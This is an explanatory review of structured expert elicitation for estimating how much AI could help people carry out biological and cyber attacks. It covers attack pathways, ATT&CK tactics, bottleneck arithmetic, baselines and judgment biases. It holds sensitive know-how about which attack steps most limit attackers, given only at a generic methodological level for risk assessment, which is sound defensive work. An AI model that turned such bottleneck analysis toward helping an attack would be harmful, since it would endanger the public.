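# Asking Experts Which Steps Hold Attackers Back: Structured Elicitation for AI-Enabled Biological and Cyber Attacks

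## What experts are asked, and why they are asked

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for recording, comparing and combining expert judgments. Engineers and scientists use it when a decision depends on a quantity nobody has been able to measure, such as the chance of a severe reactor accident. More recently, researchers have used it to estimate how much AI systems could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks, and at which point in an attack the help would matter.

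The experts answer narrow questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cybercrime. How likely is a criminal group to develop a certain type of malicious software if it has full access to an AI model that can solve coding tasks up to a stated level of difficulty? In biology the question is more hypothetical. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) phrases it as the chance that a novice with basic scientific training would get through a given stage of the work if they attempted it.

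### Steps, baselines and uplift

An attack pathway is the sequence of steps an attacker must complete to cause a given harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain for biological attacks that runs from a malicious intention through planning and laboratory work to release. Cyber specialists have similar schemes. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, uses one from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which has seven stages from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective.

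Opening a restaurant works the same way. The owner needs premises, a licence, equipment, a cook and customers, and can't run a restaurant if any one of them is missing. If the licence takes a year and everything else takes two months, the licence is the rate-limiting step, or bottleneck, which is the step that most limits the overall chance of success or speed. The step that most limits the chance of success can differ from the one that most limits speed, so an organiser has to say which is meant. Software that gets the licence application right the first time might bring the opening forward by months, while software that writes a menu in ten seconds will not bring it forward at all.

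New technology can also remove a step. Someone opening a restaurant no longer has to buy kitchen equipment if they rent a kitchen that already has it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a study of an AI model for designing proteins, says that new tools may make some steps of a biological attack easier and let an attacker skip others.

The baseline is the estimate for someone without the AI help, and uplift is the change from the baseline that the help causes. A restaurant owner without an AI adviser still has cookery books, websites and friends in the trade, so the fair comparison is with an owner who has all of those. Early research on AI and biology lacked this kind of comparison. Peppin and colleagues point out that a 2023 exercise, in which students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, had no comparison group working from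 the internet alone. The exercise could show that the chatbots supplied information, but not how much they added to what a search engine would have found.

Researchers measure AI systems in two main ways. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to score a model, much as an examiner might give the restaurant adviser a written test on food hygiene and bookkeeping. An uplift trial compares people who do a task with AI help to people who do it without. In the restaurant example, twenty owners would get the adviser, twenty would not, and the researchers would count how many in each group open. Trials come much closer to measuring what a risk assessor wants to know, but Murray and colleagues built their method on benchmarks because trials are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested, which newer models soon overtake.

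Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and mentoring and that written instructions do not fully convey. A baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, but a recipe that says "until smooth and elastic" is of limited use to someone who has never kneaded any. Laboratory work depends heavily on this kind of skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still counts limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill among the significant barriers for non-experts, even where AI makes information easier for them to get. Anterola and colleagues accept that the barrier exists now but argue that laboratory automation and AI coaching are weakening it, so any reassurance based on it needs regular checking.

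Many of the specialists whom Righetti (2025) interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* said that no single technical step currently blocks every attempt at causing an epidemic, and that removing one barrier would not make success certain. They compared the barriers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. If the barriers work this way, easing two together can raise the danger by more than the sum of easing each alone, because the chances of passing successive steps multiply. Experts therefore need to judge the steps in combination as well as one at a time.

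### Why there is so little to count

There are almost no past large biological attacks from which to estimate how often they occur. Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era at effectively zero, and the few historical cases differ widely in who carried them out and how.

The absence of attacks puts an upper limit on how large the risk has been, but it does not show which step held attackers back. Righetti reports that the usual explanation is technical difficulty, which also discourages people from trying. If few people try, researchers cannot tell from the record whether a step defeats nearly everyone or whether hardly anyone has reached it. A group that gives up after months of failed laboratory work also has every reason to keep quiet, so the failures that would show which step stops attackers mostly go unrecorded.

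Cyber attacks are common, but people disclose them selectively. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputation, and criminals may publicise a theft to force a payment but not mention their failed attempts. Anterola and colleagues compare the $16.6 billion in losses that the FBI's complaint centre recorded from 859,532 complaints in 2024 with an early 2026 estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). Reported losses badly understate the total harm, though under-reporting explains only part of this thirtyfold gap, because the larger figure covers the whole world and includes spending on defence.

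Records that mention AI are even scarcer. Murray and colleagues judged that there were too few reports of AI-related incidents for robust quantitative analysis, and added that old incidents may be a poor guide to new models. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents of all kinds with companies' disclosures, relied on databases built from media coverage. These databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. An AI developer can see more than the press. Rodriguez and colleagues had over 12,000 instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued. Such a catalogue shows what attackers wanted from AI, but it provides little evidence about whether an attack would have failed without AI.

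Experiments fill part of the gap. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion study to Murray and colleagues' method, describes controlled trials of attack success with and without AI as the ideal evidence. But nobody can ethically carry out a biological attack to its conclusion, and a simulated company network differs from a real one with staff defending it. Someone therefore has to judge how laboratory and simulation results carry over to actual attackers.

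### What judgment can and cannot supply

A virologist who has trained thirty students knows roughly how many of them failed at a technique the first time, though no journal has published the rate. Someone who investigates network intrusions knows where intruders tend to get stuck. Elicitation turns this kind of experience into an estimate with a range and a stated reason, which other people can dispute. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) write in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that expert judgment brings together scattered and often contradictory evidence but does not create knowledge.

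Murray and colleagues ran a small test of whether a specialist could detect false probabilities. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the written reasons for them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and concerns attacks without AI, a subject he knew from long experience.

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, warns that on some topics no experts know enough to make informed predictions. The effect of a future AI system may be one of these topics, because few people know both how attacks work in practice and what current AI models can do. Suitable specialists were so scarce, and the sessions so demanding, that the companion cyber study used a human panel to estimate AI's effect in only one of its attack scenarios. It used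 language models to simulate experts for the others.

Later events also do little to correct the biological estimates. Assessors can check cyber estimates against breach reports and simulated intrusions, but Anterola and colleagues argue that in biology, elicitation can only refine the experts' figures and attach ranges to them, not validate them against attacks that have never happened. A year without an attack is about as likely if the annual risk is one in a hundred as if it is one in a thousand, so it does little to show which estimate is better.

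For these reasons, elicitation should supplement measurement, not replace it. Kotra and colleagues refused to accept it as a substitute for data that an applicant could reasonably obtain, and recorded the Commission's earlier complaint that the US Department of Energy was relying on experts when it should have been gathering measurements. There is a similar temptation in AI, since a panel costs less than a laboratory trial. Experts are still worth asking when time is short. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls formal elicitation one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence, and a company that releases AI models is in that position every few months.

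### How it differs from asking around

An interview lets the expert choose what to talk about and how vaguely. Interviews are good for discovering steps that the organiser had overlooked, and many elicitations start with them, but two experts who both call a step "very hard" may have quite different probabilities in mind. An opinion poll measures how many experts hold a view. Anterola and colleagues cite a survey based on 130 expert interviews in which about 76% expressed concern about the misuse of AI in biology, but that figure does not estimate how likely anyone is to complete any step.

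Even a careful, well-sourced estimate by a single author reflects one person's blind spots. Righetti built his own model of the risk that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic, then asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to review it and give their own figures. Their review is a useful check, but because they were responding to his report, their agreement with him is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had started from scratch.

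Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, call a procedure structured if it uses more than one expert, avoids unstructured round-table discussion, and has questions whose answers someone could in principle check. Kotra and colleagues add documentation and a division of labour, in which subject specialists supply the judgments, a generalist who understands how the results will be used helps shape the questions, and a specialist in probability trains the panel to express beliefs as numbers.

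### The precedent in nuclear safety

These rules came largely from reactor safety. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed its first study of severe accidents at two commercial reactors, using probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a series of events and estimates the probability of each. Critics attacked the study, which lacked a comprehensive analysis of uncertainty, among other weaknesses. The Commission's next major assessment, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and used a formal protocol for questions with little or no operating experience behind them. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, list the protocol's principles, which include choosing experts for diversity of opinion, training them against common biases in estimating probabilities, and documenting the findings fully. After outside reviewers criticised the draft, the staff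 tightened the procedure into nine steps.

Nuclear regulators also learned how much the procedure can affect the answer. In the 1980s Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory elicited judgments on earthquake hazard at 69 reactor sites in the eastern United States, and an industry institute did the same for 56 of those sites. Both used essentially the same data, but their results differed significantly. Kotra and colleagues report that a later review traced the difference mostly to how each project combined its experts' answers.

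The precedent applies only partly to attacks. Operators can log how often pumps and valves fail. Attackers, unlike equipment, look for another route when defenders strengthen protection on the first.

### Who uses the answers

AI developers use experts' answers to decide what to test. Rodriguez and colleagues asked experts for the relative cost of each phase in past cyberattacks and combined the answers with Google's intelligence on real intrusions. They identified the phases that hindered attackers most and chose tests aimed at those phases. They concluded that existing tests paid much attention to exploiting software flaws and too little to reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access to a network once inside.

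People who design evaluations and trials also have to decide which steps to test. Peppin and colleagues urged them to study the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities, instead of testing only what a model knows about biology. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues found that most biological tests still focused on planning and laboratory knowledge, and that the later stages of an attack had no agreed tests. An elicitation can show whether this gap matters by having experts estimate how much the overall risk would change if AI made one of the untested steps easier.

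Governments need experts' answers to use thresholds for AI risk. Aviation regulators can require that certain catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours because engineers can estimate the rate. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act describe catastrophic AI risks in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Relating a model's test scores to harm on that scale requires estimates for all the steps in between. When Anterola and colleagues tried to do this for cyber attacks, they had to use their own illustrative values, which they hoped estimates elicited from experts would replace. For biology, they concluded that the evidence did not yet support a defensible number.

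An organiser who wants to supply such numbers must make a series of choices, each of which limits the next. The first is the scenario, meaning who attacks, what they attack and how. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations in cyber before pruning. Next come the division of the pathway into steps, the quantity to estimate at each step (a probability, a cost, a length of time), the baseline, and a description of the AI help precise enough that the experts picture the same thing. The organiser then recruits a panel, picks a protocol such as Delphi or IDEA, and decides whether the experts will see one another's names and answers, whether to score them on questions with known answers, and how to combine their estimates. Someone must also decide who may read the results, since a ranked list of an attack's hardest steps could interest an attacker. There is little firm guidance on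 these choices. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found a lack of empirical evidence behind the recommendations for almost every choice of method, and Hanea and colleagues observe that the size and make-up of a panel often depend on the resources available.

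## Breaking an attack into steps

Before a panel can estimate probabilities, the organiser has to write down who the attacker is and what they must do. The chance of "getting into the network" depends on the attacker and the target, so a hobbyist attacking a bank and an intelligence service attacking a dental practice have very different chances of success. SaferAI, the research organisation behind Murray and colleagues' method and its companion cyber study, published detailed rules for this work in December 2025. These rules are useful for seeing the drawbacks of each choice.

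### Fixing who attacks, what and how

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defines a scenario by its actor, its target and its vector, meaning the method of attack. The actors come from a five-level scale, from amateur hackers to the most capable state agencies. The team took the targets from American and British lists of critical infrastructure and grouped them by what attracts attackers. It left out the target's level of defence, because that follows from the target, and the attacker's intent, because that follows from the actor and vector.

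The team narrowed the list to nine scenarios by favouring attacks that have been common and discarding unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. It also removed near-duplicates and any scenario in which it expected AI to add little. That last filter saves a lot of work, but it means the nine scenarios cannot show how much AI matters to cybercrime in general. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the target, so that the team could check whether AI helps attackers succeed against larger, better-defended victims.

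The usual division in biology is coarser. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) separates a planning and design phase from a physical phase, in which someone has to acquire materials and do laboratory work. A chatbot can complete much of a planning task by itself but can only advise the person doing the physical work, so an organiser who merges the two phases will get estimates that are hard to interpret. Batalis draws the steps in a line for simplicity but warns that in practice people backtrack, repeat steps and do them in a different order.

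### Necessity, order and dependence

The simplest model of an attack is a chain of necessary steps, in which failure at any one ends the attempt. The chance of overall success is then a product of conditional success probabilities:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

The word "given" matters because the groups that reach a later step tend to be more skilled than those that started. Suppose that half of all groups are skilled and pass any step 80% of the time, while the other half pass 20% of the time. The average success rate across all groups is 50% per step, so multiplying the rates for two steps gives 25%. The true figure is 34%, because most of the groups that reach the second step are skilled, and 68% of those that reach it pass. Asked about step two, an expert will answer 50% if they think about all groups and 68% if they think only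 about those that got that far. Unless the question specifies which groups to consider, a panel may well give a mixture of the two.

SaferAI's experts had to consider only the previous step and the AI system's benchmark score. The cyber study justifies this shortcut on the grounds that an attack fails if any step fails. That reasoning holds when an attacker must pass all the earlier steps to reach the next one. It is weaker for this model, because the study also says that its steps need not follow the order an attacker carries them out in. Experts would find it hard to picture the condition "given the previous step" if the previous step on the form might come later in the attack.

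### Trees, chains and matrices

Engineers have two standard ways to diagram failures. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and branches into what might happen next, with a probability on each branch. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works backward to its causes, joining them with AND where all must occur and OR where one is enough. Murray and colleagues built their models more like fault trees, starting from the harm and asking what was necessary or sufficient to produce it.

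An attack tree applies similar logic to an intruder. The attacker's goal is at the top, and below it are the different sets of steps that would achieve it. This makes it the most natural way to show alternative routes, but SaferAI's team decided against it. They would have had to pick a specific computer network and treat it as typical of thousands of others. Data on individual network set-ups is sparse, and experts might have had to supply an unmanageable number of probabilities.

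The alternative is a generic list of stages. Lockheed Martin's seven-stage scheme, the Cyber Kill Chain, is short and runs in order. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, is longer. The version that SaferAI used has 14 tactics, each of which is something an attacker wants to achieve:

- before entry: reconnaissance and resource development (preparing tools and accounts);
- getting in and staying in: initial access, execution (running malicious code), persistence, privilege escalation (gaining more powerful permissions) and defense evasion;
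- exploring the network: credential access, discovery and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others);
- finishing: collection, command and control, exfiltration (removing data) and impact.

ATT&CK lists techniques under each tactic, which are specific ways of achieving it. SaferAI chose this scheme because its 14 tactics can describe a crude three-step fraud as well as a long espionage operation. But an attacker may skip tactics, reorder them or repeat them, so an organiser still has to turn the list into a pathway.

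### Which steps to keep and which to split

SaferAI dropped a tactic from its model if the team saw no clear way that failing at it would end the attack. They sometimes kept reconnaissance and resource development with a success rate of 100%, reasoning that an attacker who fails at these never launches an attack. Such failures instead lower the number of attempts per year, which is a separate number in the model. Good preparation is modeled as higher success at later steps, for example when a better-researched email persuades more people to click.

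This way of counting is consistent, but it can mislead anyone who uses the results to find bottlenecks. AI help with reconnaissance will appear in the model as an improvement in initial access or execution. A reader who ranks the tactics by uplift could conclude that reconnaissance hardly matters, even though some of the uplift came from it.

The next decision is whether to split a tactic into techniques. The team did so only when AI skill at the techniques had to be measured differently, and then included only the techniques essential to the scenario. They did not split a tactic when nobody could say how the attacker would carry it out, such as how a state agency would get into a network, or when nearly all attackers succeed at it.

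Murray and colleagues explain the trade-off behind these rules. Narrow steps are easier to match with a benchmark and show how AI is helping. But an expert asked whether a state agency will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such agencies succeed by any method. If the organiser asks about three named methods instead, the estimate leaves out all the others. Experts may also picture different versions of each narrow step, so their combined answers describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

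Where the team did split a tactic, they joined its techniques in one of three ways. Opening a restaurant offers a parallel for each. The owner needs both a licence and premises, which is AND. They can apply to two banks and need only one to agree, which is OR. They can sign only one of two leases, which is CHOICE. If technique A works 30% of the time and technique B works 40% of the time, and the two are independent, the results differ widely:

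| How the techniques are joined | Chance of completing the tactic |
|---|---|
| AND: both must work | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% |
| OR: the attacker can try both and needs one | 0.3 + 0.4 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 58% |
| CHOICE: the attacker can try only one | 30% to 40%, depending on which they pick |

The OR figure depends heavily on the techniques being independent. If both fail because of the same alert security team, they will tend to fail together. In the extreme case where A works only when B does, having both gives the attacker a 40% chance of success, the same as having B alone.

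### Fifty estimates and the 85% cut-off

Even a well-pruned model requires a lot of work from experts. SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten factors, and the team wanted estimates for each at five levels of AI capability, or 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. That comes to 200 numbers, plus written reasons, and the experts went through the whole exercise twice. According to the cyber study, the process takes weeks or months of part-time work.

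To shorten the elicitation, the team did not ask about any factor whose baseline probability was 85% or more. This rule is easy to defend for a single step, because raising its success rate from 85% to 100% multiplies the attack's overall chance of success by at most 1.18. Raising a step from 20% to 100% would multiply it by five.

The rule can miss a large combined effect when it excludes several steps. Four steps at 85% have a joint success rate of 52%, so an AI system that made all four certain would nearly double the attacker's chances, and the panel would not have been asked about any of them. The baseline figures are also uncertain. A step that the organisers put at 85% from patchy incident reports might have a true success rate of 65%, which would leave room for a substantial gain.

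A high success rate also depends on who is attempting the step now. Experienced criminals may pass it 90% of the time because people who would fail have never tried. If AI tools attract newcomers who pass it only 40% of the time, a model that leaves the step at 90% will overstate their success at it by a factor of more than two. The step will then be a bottleneck for the newcomers, the group whose arrival assessors most want to understand. The rule can also hide steps that are reliable but slow. Nearly everyone may finish a task that takes months, and AI could shorten it. SaferAI's model can account for that effect through the number of attempts per year, but the expert estimating that number has to remember to include it.

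As a quick safeguard, the organiser could ask experts in a single question how likely an attacker is to get through all the skipped steps, with and without the AI. If the two answers differed by much, the organiser could go back to the individual steps.

### Routes that nobody listed

An organiser can add a branch called "any other route" for whatever the list has missed, but experiments give little reason to trust the number people put on it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be responsible. Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the tree without three of its main branches. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to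 14.0%. Experienced mechanics did better but still made only about half the adjustment they should have. People also judged a branch more important when the researchers split it in two.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, again found that when branches were missing from a tree, people did not move all of their probability to "all other". They tested whether this happens because people fail to think of the missing causes, find the category ambiguous, or assume that a credible-looking tree is nearly complete. An expert who receives a tidy attack diagram from a respected institute could underestimate what it leaves out for any of these reasons.

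Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so a more detailed description of the same event tends to seem more likely. In one of their experiments, people put the chance that a death had a natural cause at 58%, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

Professional training does not remove the effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", which they put at 50%. The others saw the same list with three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The longer list also cut the average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, from 31% to 16%.

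In another of their experiments, 52 doctors read about a man who had had a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four possible outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the chances should have added up to 100%, but the average estimates added up to 164%. With only two possible outcomes, the total was about 100%. Medical students asked about survival put the man's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and those asked about death put his chance of dying at 21%.

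For attack pathways, this suggests that asking whether an attacker will pass or fail a given step is fairly safe. Asking separately about five alternative routes is riskier, because the answers may well add up to more than the attacker's total chance of success. A route that the organiser describes in detail will also look more dangerous than one covered by a single phrase. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. An organiser can also have the panel list missing routes before giving any numbers, and show each half of the panel a tree divided differently to see how much the division changes the answers.

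### Overlaps, blurred edges and long chains

Double counting happens when two steps on the list include the same obstacle. Suppose antivirus software stops 40% of attempts to run a malicious program, and experts account for this by giving the "execution" step a 60% chance of success. If the model also has a "defense evasion" step at 60% for the same software, multiplying the two gives 36% instead of 60%, because the software is counted twice. For this reason, SaferAI's team left defense evasion out of some models or set it to 100%.

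Vague boundaries cause errors that are harder to see, because each expert's answer may be correct for the step that expert has in mind. If each recipient of a fraudulent email has a one in a thousand chance of falling for it, a campaign that reaches 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of fooling at least one, assuming that they respond independently. Two experts who agree completely could therefore write down 95% and 0.1% because one is estimating for the whole campaign and the other for a single target. The cyber study deals with this by giving the campaign's preparatory steps a 100% success rate and estimating everything else per target.

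Repeated steps have a similar problem. An intruder may move between machines many times in one attack, but the experts had to give a single probability covering all those moves. To do so, they had to imagine how many moves there would be and how much easier each became after the first, which, according to the study, may have lowered the quality of their answers. The model also treats every step as either a success or a failure, so it cannot represent an intruder who gets in but leaves traces that help the defenders later.

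Some attacks have no obvious last step. One SaferAI scenario follows a broker who steals login details and sells them to other criminals. Most of the harm comes after the sale, when a buyer uses the details in their own attack, so a pathway that stopped with the broker would miss it. The team added a rough estimate for the buyer's part and suggested joining complete models end to end in future.

Long chains make success look very unlikely even when no single step seems hard. Fourteen steps at 80% each give an overall chance of 4.4%, and fourteen at 70% give 0.7%. These products are correct if every step is necessary, the attacker gets one try at each, and each probability is conditional on passing the earlier steps. Real attackers can often try again, and three independent tries at a step with a 40% success rate give a 78% chance of passing it. The mixture of skilled and unskilled groups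 also matters much more over a long chain. With ten steps, multiplying the average rate of 50% gives about 0.1%, while the true figure is about 5%, and nearly all of the successes come from the skilled half.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives an early example of this. A calculation early in the Apollo programme produced an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back, which put the agency off quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. Apollo later landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. The handbook does not say which assumptions made the figure so low, so it is unclear whether the length of the chain was to blame. But the episode shows how an implausible total can discredit a method that might have been repaired. A panel can guard against this by estimating the whole attack directly as well as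 step by step, then looking for the cause of any large difference.

### Attackers who choose their route

Attackers' ability to switch routes was central to a dispute over the bioterrorism risk assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security completed in 2006. The assessment used a large event tree in which some branches represented attackers' decisions, with probabilities that came from experts. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a National Academies committee objected to treating an intelligent adversary's choices as random events. It recommended models in which attackers pick the option that best serves their aims, and advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected its flaws.

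A tree with fixed branch probabilities can overstate how much a defense reduces risk. For example, an attacker might have two routes, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with 25%. Experts think attackers are equally likely to take either, so the tree gives an overall chance of 27.5%. Defenders then strengthen the first route until it works only 5% of the time. With the branch probabilities fixed, the overall chance falls to 15%, and the defenders seem to have almost halved the risk. But an attacker who always takes the easier route would switch to the second, so their chance of success would fall only from 30% to 25%.

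Fixed branches can hide the effect of AI in the same way. Suppose that 90% of attackers use a route that works 30% of the time, because the alternative works only 10% of the time. An AI system then raises the alternative's success rate to 60%. If the tree keeps the old split between the routes, overall success rises from 28% to 33%. If all the attackers notice the change and switch, it rises to 60%.

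Brown and Cox (2011) extended the criticism in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Attackers can research their options before they act, so they may know things about a route that the defenders' experts do not. The experts' probabilities can then differ from those attackers act on, even if the experts are unbiased and well calibrated. Brown and Cox recommended choosing defences that work across a range of possible attacker beliefs.

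Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the event tree in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that its probabilities can express the analyst's uncertainty about what a deliberate adversary will do, so using them need not imply that the attacker acts at random. They also argued that no single method was likely to be enough for so new a problem. Models of a calculating attacker have difficulties too, since someone has to specify what the attacker wants and knows, and real groups may stick to a familiar method when a better one is available.

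The reply holds only if the experts revise the branch probabilities whenever the defences or the available tools change. A panel on AI should therefore estimate, at each level of AI capability, how likely attackers are to choose each route and how likely they are to succeed on it. SaferAI's panel revised its success estimates at every level, but each scenario followed a single pathway, so the model cannot represent attackers switching to a different one.

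## What to measure at each step

Once the organiser has settled the steps, the panel needs a quantity to estimate at each one. An expert asked which step is most limiting could name the one people fail most often, the slowest, the most expensive or the one fewest people know how to do, and these can all be different steps.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Take an attack with four necessary steps, whose conditional success probabilities are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. An attacker who gets one try at each has an overall chance of

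P = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.008,

or 80 successes in 10,000 attempts.

Suppose something raises the probability of one step from p to q and leaves the others unchanged. The other factors cancel when we divide the new product by the old one, so P grows by a factor of q/p. Since q can't exceed 1, improving a step can multiply P by at most 1/p. The table adds an imaginary AI system that helps with steps 3 and 4.

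| Step | Baseline chance (p) | Largest possible gain (1/p) | Chance with AI (q) | Gain from AI (q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

Step 4 is the hardest, and perfecting it would make the attack ten times as likely to succeed. But this AI system improves the attacker's chances at that step by only 20%, perhaps because the step depends on tacit knowledge. Most of the added risk comes from step 3, where the AI triples the attacker's chances. Together, the two gains multiply P by 3.6, to 0.0288. A developer who tested the system only on the hardest step would miss the larger gain at step 3.

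Halving the chance that attackers complete any one step halves P, so defenders gain as much by cutting step 1 from 0.8 to 0.4 as by cutting step 4 from 0.1 to 0.05. They should look for the step where halving takes the fewest resources, which may not be the one attackers find hardest.

The formula assumes that a change at one step does not affect the probabilities at later steps, which may be false if AI helps less skilled groups get through. Suppose 100 groups reach step 3. At baseline, 20 pass it, and 2 of those pass step 4. With AI help, 60 pass step 3, but the 40 extra groups are less skilled and only 2 of them pass step 4, for a total of 4. The attacker's chances double instead of tripling, because the pass rate at step 4 falls from 10% to under 7%. An expert asked about step 4 therefore needs to know whether the groups reaching it had AI help earlier.

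Two of the measures reliability engineers use to rank the parts of a system by importance apply directly to the steps of an attack. *Risk achievement worth*, as *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) defines it, is the risk if a given feature always fails, divided by the present risk. If the feature is the defence at one step, the attacker always passes that step when the defence fails, so the ratio is 1/p. *Improvement potential*, which *Reliability Modeling, Analysis and Prediction of Wireless Mobile Communications* (2018) describes, is how much the chance of the whole system working would rise if one part were perfect. For step 4, that is 0.08 − 0.008 = 0.072.

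In a single chain, the two measures rank the steps identically. They can differ when an assessor compares attacks, because a tenfold increase in a one-in-a-million chance of success adds less than one in 100,000. Both measures also assume that the step becomes certain to succeed, which AI help is unlikely to achieve. *RIoTS* (2019), a study of supply-chain risks in internet-connected devices, acknowledges that nobody can remove all risk and suggests using a realistic level instead. For an attack step, that means asking experts for q instead of assuming it is 1.

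### Ratings, rankings and headcounts

A difficulty rating, such as 4 out of 5, is quick to collect, but it combines skill, effort and the chance of failure without showing how the expert weighted them. An experienced expert may rate a technique by how hard they find it or by how hard their last student found it, so the question must specify who is attempting it. Ratings are most useful early on, to decide which steps need a more careful estimate.

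Ranking forces experts to choose between steps they might otherwise have rated equally, at 4, and people who disagree about probabilities may still agree about the order. But a ranking doesn't show how much harder one step is than another. Step 4 would rank as the hardest in the example whether its chance of success was one in ten or one in a million. Experts' rankings also can't be used to calculate the effect of AI, since a step can become three times easier and keep its place.

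Experts can sometimes count the people able to do a step, for instance from the number of laboratories that use a technique. But nearly all of those people have no wish to attack anyone, so the count is no guide to the number of attackers. Counts for separate steps are also hard to combine. If 10,000 people can do one step and 5,000 can do another, anywhere from zero to 5,000 people could do both, and even if nobody can, a group could recruit one person for each step.

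A few powerful attackers may pose more of a threat than many weak ones. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled biological attackers of varying power who must each pass a series of steps. Weak actors far outnumber powerful ones in the model, but an attack is more likely to come from a powerful one. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

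Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing each step, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance. If an attack takes four steps, we would expect one success among the weak actors and six or seven among the strong. If a technology makes one of those steps unnecessary, we would expect ten successes among the weak actors and about seven among the strong. The technology can therefore change which type of actor is more likely to be behind a successful attack, and an estimate for only one type would miss that change.

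### When attackers can try again

A step with a 10% chance of success usually stops an attacker who gets only one try. If the attacker gets n independent tries, each with probability p of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten tries at a 10% step therefore give the attacker about a 65% chance of getting past it.

Allowing ten tries at step 4 raises P in the example from 0.008 to about 0.052. Step 3 is then the least likely to succeed, and perfecting step 4 would multiply P by only about 1.5 instead of ten. The AI's help with step 4 also matters less. Raising the chance per try from 10% to 12% raises the chance over ten tries from 65% to 72%, which multiplies P by about 1.1. But if an attacker could make only one try before and the AI makes ten possible, the chance of completing the step is multiplied by 6.5, even though each try is no more likely to work.

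The question should therefore state the number of tries or the period allowed. Experts also need to say why attempts fail. A 10% success rate on the first try could mean that every group has an independent 10% chance on each try, in which case about 65% of groups would succeed within ten tries. It could also mean that one group in ten has the necessary skill and always succeeds while the rest never do, in which case the rate would still be 10% after ten tries. Most real steps probably fall between these two cases, and some tries use up scarce materials or alert the defenders.

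### Time

The times for successive steps add up, while their probabilities multiply, and the slowest step may not be the least likely to succeed. Suppose the four steps take 3, 30, 5 and 2 weeks. A group that completes all of them needs 40 weeks and spends 30 of those on step 2, which half of all groups pass. Software that halved the time for step 2 would cut the total to 25 weeks without changing P. Making step 4 certain to succeed would multiply P by ten and leave the total at 40 weeks. If a group can work on two steps at once, speeding up the shorter one may save no time.

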